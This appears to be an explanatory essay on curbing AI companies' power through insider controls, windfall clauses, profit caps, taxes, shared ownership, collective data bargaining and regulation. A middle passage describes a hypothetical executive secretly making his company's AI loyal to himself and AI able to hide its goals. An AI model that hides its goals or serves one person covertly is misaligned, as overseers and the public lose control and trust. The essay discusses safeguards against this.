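Some proposals would make the firm itself less dangerous, either by limiting what its leaders can do or by sending its gains elsewhere.

| Measure | Step it acts on | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing access to the strongest systems | Better decisions | Shares dangerous abilities too |
| Limits on executives' use of AI | Political power | Executives choose the people who enforce them |
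| Windfall Clause | Reinvested gains | A firm that reinvests everything may report little profit |
| Profit caps and public-benefit status | Reinvested gains | Owners can remove them, and the firm can still grow |
| Tax on excess profits | Reinvested gains | Deductions and tax havens |
| Wider ownership | Political power | May give the state control of the firm |
| Collective bargaining over information | Reinvested gains, in the form of data | Suppliers can use other data |

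80,000 Hours suggests sharing the best AI widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. If every supermarket could buy the model the supplier itself used, the supplier would lose its advantage over them. Congress could use an equally good model to check whether the supplier's advice was biased, which the council in the Apex AI story could not do. But a model that can plan a takeover of the grocery business might also help someone plan a cyberattack, so the most powerful systems would be the hardest to share safely.

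In Kastner's story, a chief executive makes his company's AI secretly loyal to himself. Kastner thinks a concerned government could prevent this more easily than it could prevent misaligned AI. He wants tamper-proof monitoring of everyone at the company by the time AI can hide its goals. He would give the chief executive only the access the job requires and have several people approve any sensitive change. He also suggests requiring every powerful AI, including those inside the company, to follow the published rules for its behavior. This would have prevented the chief executive in the story from using a private version that never refused him.

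Suppose three people must approve any change to the AI's training, and each has a 20% chance of approving an improper request. If they decide independently, all three will approve it only 0.8% of the time. If the chief executive picked them for their loyalty, the chance that all three approve could be close to 100%. Outsiders would therefore have to appoint at least one of them. Outsiders would also need to see the full rules for the AI's behavior, because Kastner warns that a company could alter the internal version and publish only a summary.

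Stix and colleagues propose similar controls inside AI companies, including different levels of access for different staff, a board to oversee internal use of AI, and safety documents sent to government agencies before that use begins. They suggest governments could offer energy and better security in return for such information. The offer might persuade a company that needs electricity, but one with its own power stations would have less reason to accept.

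The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in 2020, is a promise by an AI company to give away part of its future profits if they become enormous. In their illustration, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. With world output at $118 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profit would give away about $175 billion, or roughly 9%. OpenAI and Anthropic would currently owe nothing, since even their combined revenue is below the first threshold.

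Signing now is attractive because a company gives up money it will probably never make. But what a company owes under the clause depends on its profits, and a firm racing to extend its lead might spend everything on chips and robots and report little profit. By the time it owed a serious sum, it might also be too powerful for anyone to make it pay.

OpenAI has already tried a profit cap. Kastner notes that OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit partly to reduce the risk of a dictatorship based on AI. In 2019 it created a company whose first investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. It dropped the caps in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a business whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit received about 26% of the shares.

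Whether that was a bad deal for the nonprofit depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the capped investors could have claimed $1 trillion in total. If the company returned that much, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps but would get $260 billion from its shares. If it returned $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. (The nonprofit can also receive more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.) The change therefore costs the public most if OpenAI becomes extremely rich, which is the scenario the caps were meant for.

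The nonprofit's power over the company also proved weaker than it looked. Its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. If AI had replaced those staff, nobody could have threatened to walk out on his behalf, but fewer people could have warned the board about him.

Other companies' structures have had mixed results. Anthropic gave a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the right to choose most of its directors. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' consent. xAI gave up its public-benefit status in 2024. In Delaware, only shareholders with a big enough stake can sue to enforce a company's public purpose, so people the company harms have to rely on those shareholders to enforce it.

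A government can tax a company without its consent. The firm in the discussion of feedback loops starts with 10% of a market and grows at 20% a year while its rivals grow at 5%. If it grows by reinvesting a 20% return, a 75% tax on returns above 8% would cut its growth to 11%. It would then take about 40 years to reach half the market, instead of 16. An ordinary profits tax would do less to narrow the gap in growth rates because it would also slow the rivals.

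The calculation fails if the firm can deduct what it reinvests. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of most new equipment, including data-centre computers, at once. This encourages investment, but the fastest-growing firms may pay very little tax as a result. A country that taxed them more heavily on its own might lose them to another, and the international minimum tax agreement now largely exempts American multinationals.

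Altman suggested in 2021 that large companies should pay the tax in shares, giving 2.5% of their market value each year to a fund owned by all adult citizens. After ten years the fund would own about 22% of each company, and people would gain from AI even if it had taken their jobs. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from an oil fund since 1982, so the idea is practical. But whoever votes the fund's shares could control every large company in the country. If nobody votes them, citizens would receive an income without any influence over how the companies are run.

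Vincent and colleagues want the people who produce information to bargain with AI companies as a group, through organisations that represent journalists, researchers or ordinary users. Clients of an AI adviser might do the same with the records of their business decisions. Suppose 100 firms have similar records. If one firm refused to share its records, the supplier might lose only $10,000, because the other firms' data would fill the gap. It would therefore offer each firm at most $10,000, or $1 million in total. If losing all the firms' records would cost the supplier $500 million, a group that could credibly refuse to share them would get a much better price. It could also forbid the supplier to use the records against its members.

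But competition law might treat such a group as a cartel. It could punish a hundred weaker companies for joining forces against one very successful company, while leaving that company alone. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask governments for explicit exemptions. Even with exemptions, the group would have little control over data that AI companies already have, and a supplier could turn to firms outside the group. Vincent and colleagues prefer bargaining to ordinary regulation because AI companies can use their political influence to weaken regulation, but the companies could also use that influence against the exemptions.

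### Does regulation restrain the largest firms or protect them?

Gavin Baker complained that regulation concentrates power in a few companies and politicians. Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied that we don't have to choose between regulating AI and spreading it widely. According to Xataka, he said good rules could restrain the leading laboratories, including his own, while giving smaller competitors more room. The AI researcher Yann LeCun took a third position, that AI should be open and distributed by default.

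Some evidence from another field supports Baker's side. The EU's privacy law, which took effect in 2018, was meant to limit what technology providers could do with people's data. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites then used 15% fewer outside providers, and the market for those providers became 17% more concentrated. Websites tended to keep the biggest providers, especially Google, so the law at first helped the largest companies gain market share.

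Fixed costs can have the same effect. If obeying an AI law costs every company $20 million a year, that is 0.03% of revenue for a company the size of Anthropic and 20% for one with revenue of $100 million. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast. A large company can afford lawyers in every state. CCIA also estimates that a single national standard would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

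Amodei pointed to California's approach, which exempts smaller companies from the most expensive duties. With a threshold of $500 million in revenue, the company with $100 million would avoid most of the $20 million in costs, and the hardest-hit company would pay at most 4% of its revenue. A young laboratory that raised billions before it had any customers would also fall below the threshold. The exemption addresses much of the complaint about costs, but Anthropic supported that law, and Amodei had an obvious interest in defending it.

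Baker has a better case against rules that require permission. If a company needed a government licence to train a powerful model, the existing laboratories would help write the tests, and a newcomer might wait a year for approval while they carried on. None of the state laws requires such a licence. Amodei also backed a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an independent body modelled on FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund to police their own industry. If the largest AI companies paid for such a body and supplied most of its experts, it could easily come to see newcomers as the main danger.

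Many of the largest AI companies do not seem to believe that regulation would protect them. Xataka reports that most of the main laboratories, though not Anthropic, signed an open letter by Nvidia's chief executive asking the US government not to impose severe restrictions on the most advanced models. That suggests they expected the rules to hurt them more than having fewer competitors would help them. They could be wrong, or thinking only of the next few years.

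Some argue that a degree of concentration would make AI safer. 80,000 Hours accepts that a developer with no competitors would have less reason to cut corners, and that fewer people would be able to misuse dangerous systems. But it argues that regulation and international agreements can reduce those risks too, and that a scramble to become the only developer would itself be dangerous.

Baker's warning about politicians is harder to answer. 80,000 Hours concedes that giving officials more oversight of AI companies could make it easier for them to seize power. A government agency that could inspect every secret model, approve every sensitive change and vote a fifth of the shares in every large company would tempt whoever won the next election to misuse it. Dividing those powers among Congress, the courts, the states and outside auditors would reduce that danger, but it would also slow the response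 to a firm growing very fast.
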